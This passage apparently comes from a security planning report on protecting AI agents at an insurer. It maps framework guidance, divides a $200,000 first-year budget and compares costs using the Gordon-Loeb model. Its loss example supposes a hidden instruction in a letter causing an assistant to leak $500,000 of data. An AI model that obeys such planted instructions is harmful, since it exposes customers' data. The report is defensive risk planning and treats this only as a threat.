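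| Incident plan | ID.IM-04, RS.MA | 5.2.2-5: create, test and maintain a plan | Rehearse the response to a compromised agent |
| Specialist products | No direct match | No provision requires one | Use filters as one layer among several |

The texts agree on what to do but don't give prices or this sequence. ETSI does tell firms to consider a control's cost and their own tolerance for risk, and warns that some risk will remain. The agencies' list of prerequisites for agents includes least privilege, short-lived credentials and a tested incident plan, which supports putting ordinary controls first.

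Megas and colleagues come closest to ranking the work. They propose a priority of 1, 2 or 3 for each outcome, which they call a subjective choice. For protecting AI systems, they give inventories of data and maps of network traffic a 1, but inventories of software only a 2. A firm can therefore add data and connections to its list early, though it is hard to map traffic between systems that nobody has listed. They also suggest separating the traffic that AI tools generate inside the firm from traffic generated by people and ordinary automated jobs.

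NIST's draft may still change. According to its *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI", NIST is still reviewing comments after three working sessions in April and May 2026.

A recommendation from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners comes before all seven steps: organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider simplifying or dropping a low-value process before automating it. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in a notice about an agent incident.

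An assistant that reads medical reports and sends emails to customers clearly goes against that advice. Many firms will go ahead anyway because the work is valuable. ETSI requires a firm to document the business need and the security risks when it decides whether to create such a system, so the insurer should at least have a manager's written reasons for building the assistant.

### Dividing $200,000

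Suppose the insurer has 600 staff, an existing security team and a dozen AI agents, and approves $200,000 for the first year. The figures below are illustrative and assume that a day of staff or contractor time costs $1,000.

| Item | Budget | What it pays for |
|---|---:|---|
| Inventory | $20,000 | 20 days to trace systems, keys and data |
| Access control | $40,000 | 35 days of repairs and $5,000 for secure key storage |
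| Agent permissions and stopping | $50,000 | 50 days to limit access by claim, add an undo period and run drills |
| Supplier checks | $15,000 | 15 days, mostly on suppliers that hold keys or customer data |
| Logging | $25,000 | 10 days of work and $15,000 for storage and search |
| Incident plan | $15,000 | 10 days and an outside specialist to run the rehearsal |
| Specialist products | $15,000 | 15 days to set up and test the model provider's own filter |
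| Reserve | $20,000 | Whatever the year's incidents reveal |

Agent permissions get the most money because changing them can reduce L, the loss from a breach, which the Gordon-Loeb model holds fixed. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a hidden instruction in a letter causes a $500,000 leak, for an expected loss of $20,000. A $15,000 filter that halves the chance saves $10,000 on average, less than it costs. A $15,000 change to the assistant's permissions that limits the leak to $50,000 saves $18,000 on average. After that change, the insurer's expected loss is $2,000, and the filter would save only another $1,000.

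This comparison could favor a filter if the assistant needs broad access to do its job, because narrowing its permissions may then be impossible. The insurer should repeat the calculation for its two or three worst cases before it signs a contract.

The reserve keeps part of the budget free to move, as the argument for learning from attacks requires. If nothing has used it after nine months, the insurer can spend it on the weakest result from its completion tests. Several signs should change the division sooner:

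| Sign | Change |
|---|---|
| The inventory finds 40 agents instead of 12 | Pause new agents and move product money to permissions |
| The firm uses chatbots but no agents | Move most of the agent money to an approved assistant and supplier checks |
| One supplier holds most of the firm's keys | Spend more on restricting and replacing those keys |
| A drill takes hours to stop an agent | Fix the stop procedure before adding any other control |
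| Planted attacks still cause harm with narrow permissions | Spend the reserve on a filter or on human approval |
| Staff leave alarms unread | Buy no more detection until someone has time to respond |
| The worst plausible loss exceeds the firm's reserves | Buy insurance, or withdraw the agent |

The insurer should not redirect its whole budget because of a single incident. It should use the reserve first, and take money from another item only if the same weakness appears again or could cause a loss the insurer cannot survive.
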